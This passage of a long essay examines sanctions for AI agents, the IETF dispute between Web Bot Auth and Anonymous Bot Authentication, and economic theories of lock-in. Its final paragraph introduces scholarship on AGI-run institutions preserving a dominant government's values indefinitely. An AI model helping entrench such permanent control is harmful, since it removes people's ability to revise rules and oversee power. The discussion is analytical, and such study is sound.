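They find a precedent in maritime law. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself. If the owners don't defend it and satisfy the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the judgment. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software. For this to work, the agent must be addressable, meaning it has a stable identity that others can use to find it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. A registry entry or a cryptographic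 address might provide that identity.

These sanctions do different things. In the kettle fraud, the shop lost £2,100. Revocation would protect other shops but wouldn't return the money. Seizing the agent's funds could repay the shop if the agent had an account and the money in it didn't belong to other customers. Freezing the software could preserve evidence and let the agent resume work if the court cleared it, but the court would need help from whoever ran the servers and might have to find every copy.

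If designers provide only revocation, officials will have the same penalty for an agent that forges receipts and for one that repeatedly delivers a day late. They must either exclude the late agent from the market or let it off. People disagree about how severe punishments should be and whether repaying victims matters more than preventing further harm. A system with one sanction settles much of that disagreement, even if its designers chose revocation only because it was easiest to build.

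Leibo and colleagues describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and reassemble for particular purposes. One such bundle is "sanctionability without suffrage", in which an agent can be punished but can't vote. They also discuss the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it. A registry modelled on ship arrest would have procedures for claims against agents but none for claims on their behalf. Leibo and colleagues want communities to choose the bundle that suits each case, but if builders supply only the means of punishment, they will have made part of that choice already.

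### Who may operate or amend it

Joerges's account of control rights is most useful here. Under the A-corp proposal, an action without the company's certificate has no legal effect, so whoever could refuse or cancel certificates could stop an AI-run company from signing contracts or spending its money, whatever the rest of the law allowed.

Suppose a group of five AI companies runs the registry and starts requiring every agent that renews its registration to use a model whose provider monitors it continuously. The companies might sincerely regard this as a safety measure, but it would also exclude agents that people run privately on their own computers with freely available models, and those agents compete with the companies' products. No legislature would have voted on the requirement, and the excluded agents' principals might learn of it only when their renewals failed.

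Kaminski (2023), drawing on Reidenberg, describes technology as a regulatory force that people outside the legal system create in their own institutions. She argues that lawmakers need to understand and engage with those people and institutions, and notes that Reidenberg thought law would inevitably reach the new networks. A legislature could, for instance, require the five companies to publish proposed conditions and hear objections before changing the registry.

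The operators might answer that consultation is too slow when criminals can create new agents in seconds. Winner thought that societies dependent on large technical systems often let such claims of practical necessity override arguments about liberty or justice. He distinguished technologies that require a particular form of authority from those that are only compatible with it, and argued that an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command. A registry may similarly need someone who can suspend an agent within minutes. But other people could write the grounds for suspension, and an independent judge could review the decision the next day.

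### Value-laden systems can still be easy to change

None of this establishes lock-in, because a system can contain many contestable values and still be easy to change. Winner himself called most of his examples "relatively flexible", and noted that people were already redesigning and rebuilding things that had excluded disabled users. Software should be easier to rebuild than a pavement. If a registry has no field for a principal's reply, its operators may be able to add one in an afternoon.

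The protocols provide some evidence of this flexibility. Kang and Diponegoro report that ERC-8004 incorporated reputation about six months after researchers had identified its absence as a gap. Developers could use A2A's extension mechanism to add voting, dissent records or human escalation without replacing the protocol. Nobody had proposed such an extension in the more than six months A2A had been public, but that may reflect a lack of demand rather than difficulty in making the change. Kang and Diponegoro thought extensions could narrow the gap significantly within six to twelve months.

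Critics can reply that a reversible tool may have irreversible effects. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II added new moulding machines to his Chicago factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory abandoned them after three years. By then, Winner writes, they had served their purpose of destroying the skilled workers' union. Similarly, a small company might go bankrupt after a registry wrongly revoked its agents, even if the registry's operators corrected the rule a month later.

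That would seriously and permanently harm the company, but the corrected rule would govern everyone who registered afterwards. To show that the original norm was locked in, critics would need evidence of how difficult or expensive switching would be, which a system's design alone can't provide.

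## Two ways to authenticate a bot, and the rules each allows

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is considering two designs for authenticating bots. A bot is any program that visits websites automatically, including AI agents, search engIne crawlers and link checkers. Web Bot Auth lets a website find out which service sent a bot, while Anonymous Bot Authentication lets it find out only that someone it trusts has vetted the bot. The engineers who disagree about these designs mostly agree about how they work, so their dispute is a good test of whether an identity system can be neutral between rules.

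### How websites recognise bots now

Bots cost websites money. The BBC estimated that bots made 23% of requests to bbc.com, despite its robots.txt file, and took between 10 and 100 million pages a day, according to the minutes of a July meeting in Madrid (IETF, 2025). Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that automated visitors accounted for more than half of the traffic to those sites by September 2026.

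Most websites rely on the user-agent string and the IP address to tell bots apart. The user-agent string is text that a visitor's software sends to identify itself, and anyone can copy another bot's. The IP address is harder to fake, but a cloud provider's customers share addresses and change them often. Nottingham (2026) points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that blocking an address also blocks everyone else who uses it, and that people blocked by mistake have no way of learning why.

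Honest bot operators also want a better way to authenticate their bots. A bot that moves to another cloud provider loses the reputation attached to its old address, which hurts small operators most because they seldom have their own addresses. Google told the Madrid meeting that it didn't want other bots to damage its crawler's reputation.

### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version of Web Bot Auth. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare and Sandor Major at Google. For the agent that buys a kettle, it would work like this:

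1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a reserved address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page from the shop, it signs the request with the private key. The request also gives the directory's address, the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The shop fetches the directory, finds the public key and uses it to check the signature. It keeps a copy of the key for later visits.
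4. If the signature is valid, the shop can log, limit, admit or block the agent by the directory's address.

An impostor without the private key can't produce a new signature. But a valid signature doesn't show that the company is honest or that the principal authorised the purchase. It may not even show what the agent bought, because the signature must cover the shop's domain name but doesn't have to cover the page or the contents of the order. Anyone who intercepted a request with the minimum signature could reuse it for a different order at the same shop until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026).

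The directory's address identifies a service, not the person or organization an agent acts for or a running copy of the agent. If the company uses one directory for all its customers' agents, a shop that blocks the address turns away all of those customers.

Meunier and Major say they don't define a way to revoke keys. If a thief steals the private key, the company can remove the matching public key from its directory, but each shop will keep accepting the thief's signatures until it refreshes its copy of the directory. In their example, shops may keep a copy for a day, and the company has no way to warn them sooner.

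Only the company can remove a key. A shop that the agent has cheated can block the agent from its own site, but it cannot use the protocol to warn other shops. Web Bot Auth therefore lacks the market-wide revocation that Hadfield wants from a registry, and anyone who wanted it would have to build it on top of the protocol.

Even a shop's own block may not last, because a company can abandon one address and publish its keys at another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since their protocol is for honest bots that want websites to recognise them. A cautious website therefore has a reason to admit only bots on a list of those it already knows, which a dishonest operator can't easily get onto, although this also keeps out every honest newcomer.

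### Anonymous Bot Authentication, step by step

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes anonymous credentials instead. An anonymous credential is a cryptographic proof that its holder belongs to an approved group, without revealing which member it is.

Suppose a consumer magazine runs a bot that compares kettle prices. The magazine first registers the bot with an anchor, an organisation that vets bots under its own policy. The anchor might check that the magazine is a registered company or charge it $100. If the bot qualifies, the anchor gives it a signed endorsement.

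On its first visit to a shop, the bot deals with a moderator, a service that the shop runs itself or uses by arrangement. The bot sends the moderator a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one. If it showed the endorsement itself, the moderator could recognise it. The proof includes a number called a nullifier, which depends on the shop's domain name and the current period, perhaps a day. If the bot uses its endorsement twice at the same shop in that period, both proofs contain the same nullifier, and the moderator can refuse the second. Two shops can't tell from their nullifiers that they have had the same visitor.

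The moderator then issues a credential that is good for a limited number of requests, say 1,000. The bot presents the credential on later visits, which takes far less computing than another zero-knowledge proof. After the bot has made all its allowed requests, the shop can refuse it, but the shop can't link those requests to each other.

These individual limits matter because an anchor might have thousands of members but only 20 that visit this shop. If the shop set a single limit of 20,000 requests for the whole anchor, one bot could use it all. The shop does, however, have to give every bot from the same anchor the same allowance, since it can't tell them apart.

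Rescorla and Barnes warn that their draft is at an early stage and has had no significant security analysis. A shop could still recognise some bots by their IP addresses, and a shop that acted as its own anchor could cheat by using a different key for each bot. Where registration is cheap, one operator can register many times and collect many allowances. Anchors could stop this by charging more or demanding more documents, but that would also exclude volunteers and small archives.

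### Which rules each design can enforce

The table compares the two designs using Nottingham's list of what websites might want from authentication. It draws on what Meunier and Major write about their proposal and what Rescorla and Barnes write about theirs.

| Rule a website might want | Web Bot Auth | Anonymous Bot Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Admit only bots on an allow list | Yes, by directory address | Not for single bots, but it can admit only bots from chosen anchors |
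| Refuse bots on a deny list | Yes, until the bot changes its address | Not for single bots, but it can refuse everyone from an anchor |
| Audit what one bot has done | Yes, by grouping the log by address | No |
| Limit each bot's requests | Yes | Yes, with the same limit for all bots from an anchor |
| Require certification or payment | Yes, if the website can find out whether the bot's operator qualifies | Yes, if an anchor checks the condition |

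Websites could approximate an allow list or deny list under Anonymous Bot Authentication if there were many anchors with narrow policies. But an anchor with only one member would identify that member. Rescorla and Barnes therefore want each anchor to cover a large group, and warn that privacy gets worse as the groups get smaller.

Nottingham reports that the engineers agree on limiting requests and auditing bots but dispute controlling which bots get in. Both designs can limit requests. Many people object to websites picking out individual bots. The anonymous design prevents this but gives up auditing to do so, because the record that shows whether a bot obeyed the rules would also let a website recognise it.

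At the working group's meeting in Montréal in November 2025, Daniel Gillmor, one of the engineers, imagined a bot from *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products. The bot wanted to see the prices an anonymous person would see but had to identify itself. With Web Bot Auth, a shop could recognise the bot and block it, or show it unusually low prices. Anonymous Bot Authentication would force the shop to treat it like every other bot endorsed by the same anchor. The shop could still show people one price and all bots another, unless the anchor also endorsed people's browsers.

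Web Bot Auth works better against the kettle fraud. A shop that caught an agent forging return receipts could publish the directory's address, and other shops could block it. Under Anonymous Bot Authentication, the shop couldn't identify the agent to other shops. The anchor could expel a dishonest member, but neither it nor the shop could match the visit to an endorsement. The shop would still have a delivery address and payment details, which might lead a court to the buyer. It wouldn't have those details for an agent that only copied its pages.

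The choice of cryptography therefore determines whether a community can later single out one bot. Suppose every shop adopts Anonymous Bot Authentication, and ten years later a legislature orders them to refuse a particular bot. The shops could not obey until somebody changed their software, whereas with Web Bot Auth they could obey the same day.

Choosing either system involves a value judgment, even though Web Bot Auth would still let a legislature forbid shops to discriminate against price-checking bots. Officials would have to enforce that law against millions of websites, each of which could quietly block a bot and give another reason. Anonymous Bot Authentication would prevent the discrimination without any officials. The choice depends on whether the extra options Web Bot Auth leaves to whoever makes the rules matter more than the extra protection Anonymous Bot Authentication gives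 bots from them.

Both pairs of authors treat the difference between their designs as a choice, and neither has misunderstood the other's mathematics. Meunier and Major advise bots that don't want to identify themselves to use some other protocol, and Rescorla and Barnes call the gaps in what their design supports "intentional rather than a deficiency".

One possible compromise is to use the pairwise identifiers from Hadfield's August workshop, which differ from shop to shop. They would let a shop audit or block a returning agent without learning who it works for. But a website could still block a magazine's bot once it worked out what the bot was doing.

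### Deployment before agreement

Meunier introduced the signature scheme to the IETF's web protocol group in a message on 15 May 2025, with a working demonstration. On 1 July, as Rijo recounts, Cloudflare began accepting the signatures in its programme for verified bots. The same day, it opened a trial that let websites charge crawlers for pages. The IETF had not yet held its first meeting on the subject.

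At that meeting, in Madrid on 21 July, the chairs asked whether the IETF was the right place for the work. 120 people said yes, one said no and six had no opinion. Participants agreed much less about what the work should be, and one of the chairs, David Schinazi, concluded that the charter clearly needed more attention.

The minutes link to the organisers' *DRAFT Charter* for the WebBotAuthN Working Group, under which the group's design "should not introduce any new 'choke points' around the identity of non-browser clients". A choke point is a node through which so much traffic passes that its controller can exclude others. The draft also called for particular attention to barriers facing new bots and websites.

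The IETF approved a charter on 23 October 2025. In the approved text, published on the IETF page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the corresponding passage commits the group to consider the burden on bots and websites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". This wording is weaker because it replaces a direct instruction with a promise to take care and no longer mentions identity. A choke point around identity lets somebody decide who takes part, whereas a bottleneck might mean only a slow server.

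IETF's *WG Review* (2025) shows that the text had already changed by the time the IETF sent it out for public comment, with a deadline of 12 October. Neither version gives a reason for the change. Mark Nottingham, who then represented Cloudflare, had told the Madrid meeting that avoiding a choke point was a goal, so the change doesn't prove that Cloudflare wanted one. The approved charter also still requires the group to address the effects on the web's openness, but later critics of a new gatekeeper would find less support in it than in the draft.

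The group met in Montréal twelve days after the approval. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, Rescorla and others wanted to define the problem before discussing solutions. Rescorla argued that the IETF should protect websites from heavy traffic without helping them discriminate between particular bots. Alissa Cooper asked whether a bot's identity was only a poor substitute for information about its behaviour. Gillmor feared that the main result would be a fast lane for wealthy companies. The chairs set aside the detailed presentations. Meunier admitted that the proposal had jumped to a solution, and Schinazi said that the chairs had perhaps "jumped the gun".

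Rescorla and Barnes published the first version of their design in April 2026, and at the July meeting the chairs scheduled 40 minutes for each proposal. On 1 September the working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft. Adoption means a group has agreed to develop a document, not that the IETF has approved it as a standard. The charter had set targets of April and August for finished documents, but the group adopted none until September. By then, Cloudflare had been using the protocol for fourteen months.

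The order of events supports part of the critics' case, because people were relying on a design that identifies bots before the standards body had agreed on what identification was for. But the objectors got a hearing, and the group considered an alternative before it adopted anything.

### Who gains from being able to identify bots

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, supports the working group's efforts to stop bots from slowing websites down or knocking them offline. But it objects to cryptographic identification because website owners could use it to block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid. It fears that a list of approved bots would close the web to researchers, archivists and start-ups. Journalists and watchdogs also use automated visits to investigate discrimination, often on websites whose owners would rather they didn't.

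Websites can already block bots by IP address, so Web Bot Auth would make an existing power more precise and easier to use. That could help some of the people EFF wants to protect. A small archive, for example, could prove its identity without buying its own IP addresses, and websites could then choose to admit it. The operators of bots that websites have a reason to dislike would be worse off.

Anonymous Bot Authentication addresses only some of EFF's concerns. It would protect a dissident's bot from a website that wanted to exclude that dissident in particular, but not a start-up that couldn't afford to pay, because websites can require payment under either design. Websites can also charge bots without identifying them. In *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, Manic (2026) describes a payment service for agents, which Cloudflare announced in August, in which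 identity is optional.

One of Cloudflare's engineers co-wrote the draft, and the company checks signatures for the websites it serves and sells them tools for admitting bots and charging them. Meunier and Major's protocol requires no central registry, and any website can check a signature itself. But Cloudflare requires operators to register their key directories before it treats their bots as verified. That registration could become a choke point for bots that need to reach many websites on Cloudflare's network, even though the protocol doesn't create one.

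The anonymous design has a similar weakness, because it takes the power to exclude a particular bot away from individual websites but leaves it with a few anchors. An anchor can turn away anyone it chooses. Registering a bot with hundreds of anchors would be tedious, so Rescorla and Barnes would like websites to settle on a small number of anchors or policies. They also suggest that a large network hosting many websites might run its own anchor, and Cloudflare fits that description.

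Cloudflare now wants websites to know more about the people behind agents. In Cloudflare's 5 November post, *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), Bryan Becker argues that agents hosted on remote servers hide their users from websites. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, summarises the complaint that websites bear the cost when a customer disputes an agent's purchase, someone abuses a password, or an agent reads an article without anyone seeing the advertisements. Becker proposes that users and websites keep the same business relationship and security duties as if the user had visited directly.

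One of Cloudflare's tools for this is a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one customer's account with an agent service. If one customer used a shared shopping agent to commit fraud, a website could block that customer and keep serving the others. This is much fairer than blocking the whole service, which is all that Web Bot Auth allows when the service's customers share a directory. The code also makes individual people easier to track, especially if it appears on more than one website.

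The working group's charter excludes the authentication of end users. Cloudflare has announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take its ideas to standards bodies, but Rijo notes that Cloudflare has not named the members. The coalition might persuade the IETF to widen the group's scope or start another. A system for identifying services has produced demand for one that distinguishes their customers, about a year after the IETF agreed to leave customers out.

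### Work on anonymous access

Companies and engineers don't divide neatly into two camps. Rescorla and Barnes build on Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), an earlier proposal that Dennis Jackson brought to a World Wide Web Consortium group on online fraud. PACT is mainly about letting people reach websites without revealing who they are, but the same cryptography works for bots. PACT led to a set of drafts called Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE), and the anonymous design takes its anchors, moderators and credentials from them.

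Meunier co-wrote both MoLE and Web Bot Auth. Google is also involved in both efforts. Major works there, and Google's name is on the technical draft for Longfellow, the zero-knowledge system that Rescorla and Barnes chose. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, has added support for Web Bot Auth. Companies like these could support anonymous credentials for some purposes and signatures for others.

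Websites could also accept both. A shop might let anonymous bots read 1,000 pages a day but require a signature to place an order. This would suit many people in the dispute, but it would leave the decision with the shop. A bot's right to remain anonymous is of little use if every website it needs requires a signature. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature gives a website no grounds for suspicion, but they leave each website free to refuse unsigned visitors.

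### How firmly the choice is set

The dispute shows that an identity system can favour some rules over others before anyone has voted on them. It is too early to tell whether the choice will last, because the adopted draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless its authors renew it, and the IETF can still amend, replace or abandon it.

Many users of Web Bot Auth have not committed to it either. Google calls its use of the signatures experimental, signs only some of its agent's requests, and advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and related checks. A website that followed this advice could easily stop using Web Bot Auth.

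OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's service for running agents also sign their requests this way. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to base their agent payment schemes on the same signatures. A website could add anonymous credentials for ordinary browsing without affecting these systems, but replacing the signatures altogether would mean changing the payment schemes too.

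One small change to the protocol gives some evidence of how hard such changes are. Early versions put the directory's address in the request as a plain piece of text. Meunier later changed the format so that one request could carry several labelled addresses. Bots must now use the new format, but websites may accept either because some deployed systems still send the old one. The change succeeded, but it affected only how software writes an address and didn't reduce anyone's control over access. Replacing signatures with anonymous credentials would stop websites from recognising individual bots, and websites that had come to depend on doing so would have a reason to resist.

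## How early choices become hard to reverse

Websites that rely on recognising individual bots will resist losing that ability, but that doesn't explain why a whole market might settle on one design in the first place. Since the 1980s, economists have explained this by the advantage that a standard gains from each new user. They still argue over the explanation, mostly using keyboards and railways as evidence. Other scholars have extended it to laws and, more recently, to AI.

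### A contest between two standards

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the basic model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Most people cite the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Imagine two standards for agent IDs. The naming standard shows shops the buyer's name, and the masking standard hides it. Half of all shops prefer naming because it helps them fight fraud, and the other half prefer masking because their customers value privacy. Each shop rates its preferred standard at 10 and the other at 6. The shop then adds 0.5 to each standard's rating for every shop already using that standard, since wider use leads more agents to carry that kind of ID. Shops enter the market one at a time in random order, and each chooses once.

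The first shop takes whichever standard it prefers. Suppose that some time later 29 shops use naming and 20 use masking. For a newcomer that prefers masking, masking is worth 10 + (0.5 × 20) = 20, and naming is worth 6 + (0.5 × 29) = 20.5. The newcomer adopts naming against its own preference. Naming then leads by ten shops, so the next newcomer has even more reason to do the same. In general, a shop gives up its preference when

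6 + 0.5*a* > 10 + 0.5*b*, which means *a* − *b* > 8,

where *a* is the number of shops using the standard it likes less and *b* is the number using the one it prefers. Once either standard leads by more than eight shops, every later shop joins it.

Until then, the lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, depending only on which kind of shop happens to come next. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the contest as gambler's ruin, the problem of two players who bet until one of them is broke. From a level start, each standard wins half the time. If a shop that rates the two equally keeps to its own preference, the contest lasts for 81 shops on average, and a standard with a head start of three shops wins two times out of three.

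Waiting also makes the result more expensive to change. When naming leads by 29 shops to 20, a subsidy of just over 0.5 would persuade the newcomer to choose masking. Once naming leads by 120 to 20, the same newcomer rates naming at 66 and masking at 20, so the subsidy would have to exceed 46. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies have no effect on a market that has locked in.

The model's shops never reconsider their choice, so it explains why newcomers follow the leader but doesn't measure what existing users would lose by switching. It also assumes that each new user adds as much benefit as the last. If the benefit of other shops' adoption stopped growing once it reached 3, no lead could outweigh the four-point difference in preference, and both standards would survive. Software that read both kinds of ID would have a similar effect, because a shop would lose little by choosing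 the less popular one.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous real example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter tended to jam when someone typed quickly. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival companies soon had mechanisms that avoided jamming, and some sold keyboards with the most useful letters in the middle row, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

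Paul David, an economic historian, attributed the QWERTY keyboard's persistence to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. David identified three conditions for lock-in: the parts of the system had to fit together, the system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and people could not easily recover what they had invested in it. Typists' skills mattered more than the equipment because manufacturers could change a machine's keys cheaply, while retraining typists was expensive. Manufacturers therefore adopted the layout typists already knew.

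David added that QWERTY was the wrong choice. August Dvorak had patented a rival keyboard in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments had reportedly shown that employers would recover the cost of retraining typists on it within ten days. If so, employers had passed up large profits for forty years.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who are sceptical of claims that markets fail, went looking for the Navy's report. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) concluded that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They retold the story in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. A second group of 18 typists practised on QWERTY and improved by only 28%. But the experimenters had measured the two groups differently.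 They compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, but used the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY typists, which concealed part of the QWERTY group's improvement. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one himself.

Earle Strong conducted a more careful trial for the US government in the 1950s, and its results pointed the other way. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of four-hour sessions to regain on Dvorak the speed they had reached on QWERTY. After that, they improved more slowly than ten typists of similar skill who practised on QWERTY.

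Douglas Puffert, an economic historian who had helped David with his research, assesses the dispute in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the field. He accepts that the cost of switching keyboards would exceed the benefit, but points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how QWERTY won, which relied on independent typing schools. He also cites an estimate by Donald Norman, an expert on ergonomics, that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. Liebowitz and Margolis put the figure at 6% at most. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, still blame David's article for spreading misconceptions.

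The QWERTY keyboard layout is good evidence that a choice can outlive the reason for making it, but not that people get stuck with something they want to escape. Anyone can now switch a computer to Dvorak in seconds without affecting anybody else, and very few people do.

Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who ran experimental markets and found no case in which people kept using an inferior product. They concluded that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. Their results count against the view that a popular agent ID must be permanent, although people in an experiment have no equipment to scrap or laws to amend.

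### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis thought that economists were using one term for several different claims. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they separated three degrees of path dependence, which an agent registry could illustrate as follows:

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. A registry might put the date before the serial number for fifty years because its first programmer did.
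- In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this when they made it. Researchers might discover, years after shops adopted an ID format, that it lets a shop work out who its anonymous customers are.
- In third-degree path dependence, people know of a better choice that would repay the cost of getting it, now or at the time, and still don't make it. Every shop might know about the leak and want a safer format that costs less than the damage, while each waits for the others to move.

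Liebowitz and Margolis regarded only the third degree as a market failure, and said that nobody had demonstrated a real example. In a second version of Arthur's model, everyone has the same preferences. Standard A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while standard B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that B's owner could sell it below cost until it caught on, then raise the price. This works if B has an owner who can foresee its success. A rule that shops must let people buy anonymously has no owner who could profit this way.

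Puffert describes a case that comes close to the third degree. British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Peter Scott, an economic historian, calculated that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% on the investment. Many of the old wagons belonged to collieries. Nineteenth-century regulations, which had protected those owners from the railways, required the railways either to carry the wagons at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons. The change came only after the government nationalised the railways and the collieries. Puffert is not sure that the case qualifies as third-degree, because Scott didn't ask what it would have cost to change the regulations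 sooner.

Liebowitz and Margolis's categories of path dependence can be hard to use for deciding whether a norm is locked in. The two economists treat the cost of switching like any other cost, so they consider it efficient to stay put if a change would cost more than it gained. But a prohibitive switching cost is what locks a choice in, so many second-degree cases count as lock-in even though no market has failed.

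The categories also measure total benefits and, as Puffert points out, leave out who wins and who loses. Suppose the naming standard saves shops £10 million a year in fraud but lets violent former partners find a few hundred people who have moved to escape them. An economist who added up the money might call the standard efficient. A legislature that put those people's safety first might still be unable to get rid of the names, so a value choice can be locked in even when it counts as efficient.

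### How railways changed their gauge

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, gives better evidence than the keyboard because engineers have often wanted to change it. Over half of the world's railways use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. George Stephenson, the British engineer who built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, had used that gauge on a coal tramway near Newcastle and kept it. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many engineers today think Stephenson's gauge is too narrow but don't think a wider one would be worth the cost of conversion.

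The gauge has outlasted the track and trains of the early nineteenth century because railways replace track and wheels at different times, and each new part has to fit the old ones. A new line also benefits from matching its neighbours' gauge. Puffert blames most of the resulting inefficiency on a lack of foresight, since early builders served local traffic and didn't expect their lines to join a continental network. David similarly warned, in an economic version of Collingridge's dilemma, that lock-in can occur before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth.

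Users can escape an early standard by agreeing to change together, as railways in the American South did in 1886. Most of them had a gauge of five feet, which interrupted traffic with the North. The change was expensive, and after agreeing on a date, the companies spent months altering wheels and driving new spikes. Then, over about two days beginning on 31 May, their workers moved one rail inward by three inches along more than 11,000 miles of track.

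The gauge change was easier than most reversals because the adjustment was only three inches, the companies already had an association through which to negotiate, and nearly all of them wanted the through traffic. Spain, by contrast, still has a different gauge from France because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion. India and Australia took more than a century to make substantial progress toward conversion.

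The Southern railways had a coordination problem, in which everyone would gain from a change but nobody wanted to go first. Changing the naming standard would also involve conflicting interests. Even if all shops could switch to masking on the same day at no cost, those that used names to catch fraud or set prices would be worse off, so agreeing on a date would not win them over.

### Why rules may be harder to change than products

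In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that political arrangements are often more persistent than technologies. A company with a bad product can lose its customers to a competitor, but citizens usually can't choose another legal system without emigrating, so competition does much less to remove bad rules. It is also harder to tell when a rule has failed. If fraud falls after a registry opens, the cause may be the registry, better card security or a strong economy.

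Pierson also thought that politicians look less far ahead than investors. A minister who replaced the registry would have to defend the expense at the next election, while a successor would enjoy the benefit. Lawmakers also often make rules hard to change in order to bind rivals who may later take office. A reformer has to get past every veto point, a person or body whose refusal can stop a change. A bill to hide buyers' names might need approval from a committee, two legislative chambers and a president, and then have to survive a court challenge.

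An existing rule creates groups with a reason to defend it. If a rule requires buyers to be named, for example, companies might sell fraud scores based on those names and spend part of the revenue on lobbying. The people who would gain from anonymity are scattered and may not know they would benefit. A group that holds power can also use it to rewrite the rules in its own favour, a source of lock-in that doesn't exist for keyboard layouts.

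David (1994) reached a similar conclusion about organisations in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, comparing the codes and channels through which their members share information to long-lasting machinery. He also argued that a common history gives people consistent expectations of each other, so they can coordinate without instructions. A registry's staff, and the banks and courts that used its records, would know what "suspended" meant in them. New categories would make some of that knowledge useless.

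Pierson's argument explains why a political decision may take a long time to win, but the decision can still take effect quickly. A legislature can order everybody to change on the same day, which solves the coordination problem that keeps separate buyers from switching. British governments left the coal wagons alone for decades, but once the state owned both the railways and the mines, the wagons disappeared quickly. Political rules may therefore last longer than products on average and still end more suddenly.

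### What could keep a rule in place

A rule in an enforcement system could persist for at least five reasons. Take again a registry that makes agents disclose their principals' names, and suppose most voters now oppose the rule.

- **Network effects.** Shops ask for names because agents supply them, and agents supply them because shops ask. A common date for switching could solve this, as it did for the Southern railways.
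- **Installed equipment.** Shops have bought checkout systems that can't process an order without a name. Puffert calls this the least interesting form of path dependence because it normally ends when the equipment wears out. It lasts longer if each new part has to work with the old ones.
- **Dependent laws.** Tax, insurance and consumer laws refer to the name in the registry. Legislators have to find and amend each of them, or the registry will need to keep collecting names for their sake.
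- **Incumbents.** The registry's operator and the companies that sell fraud scores would lose money or influence. They would oppose even a change that cost everyone else nothing.
- **Acceptance.** Shoppers may stop objecting once they are used to the rule, as Tien's argument suggests.

Network effects, incumbents and acceptance would each leave different evidence. If network effects were the only obstacle, shops would tell a pollster they wanted to change if the others did too. If incumbents were responsible, some companies would fight the change even if it cost nothing and everyone switched at once. Acceptance is the hardest to judge, because most people would eventually go from opposing the rule to supporting it.

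The five obstacles also reinforce each other. An incumbent can lobby for a law that depends on its records, and the law then gives shops a reason to buy equipment that reads those records. Removing one obstacle may achieve little while the others remain. For example, offering the British railways a better wagon would not have been enough by itself.

### Enforcers that don't defect

Humans enforce nearly all existing rules, and they sometimes refuse. In England around 1800, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was punishable by death, and juries that thought this too harsh would value the goods at 39 shillings. Police officers ignore laws they consider foolish, and soldiers have brought down governments by refusing to fire on crowds. Even loyal officials retire or die, and their successors may read the same rule differently.

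In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could remove this limit. An institution run by AGI could preserve a detailed statement of someone's values and competently pursue them for millions of years or longer. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the argument again in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a government, or an alliance of governments, that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It would take four steps:

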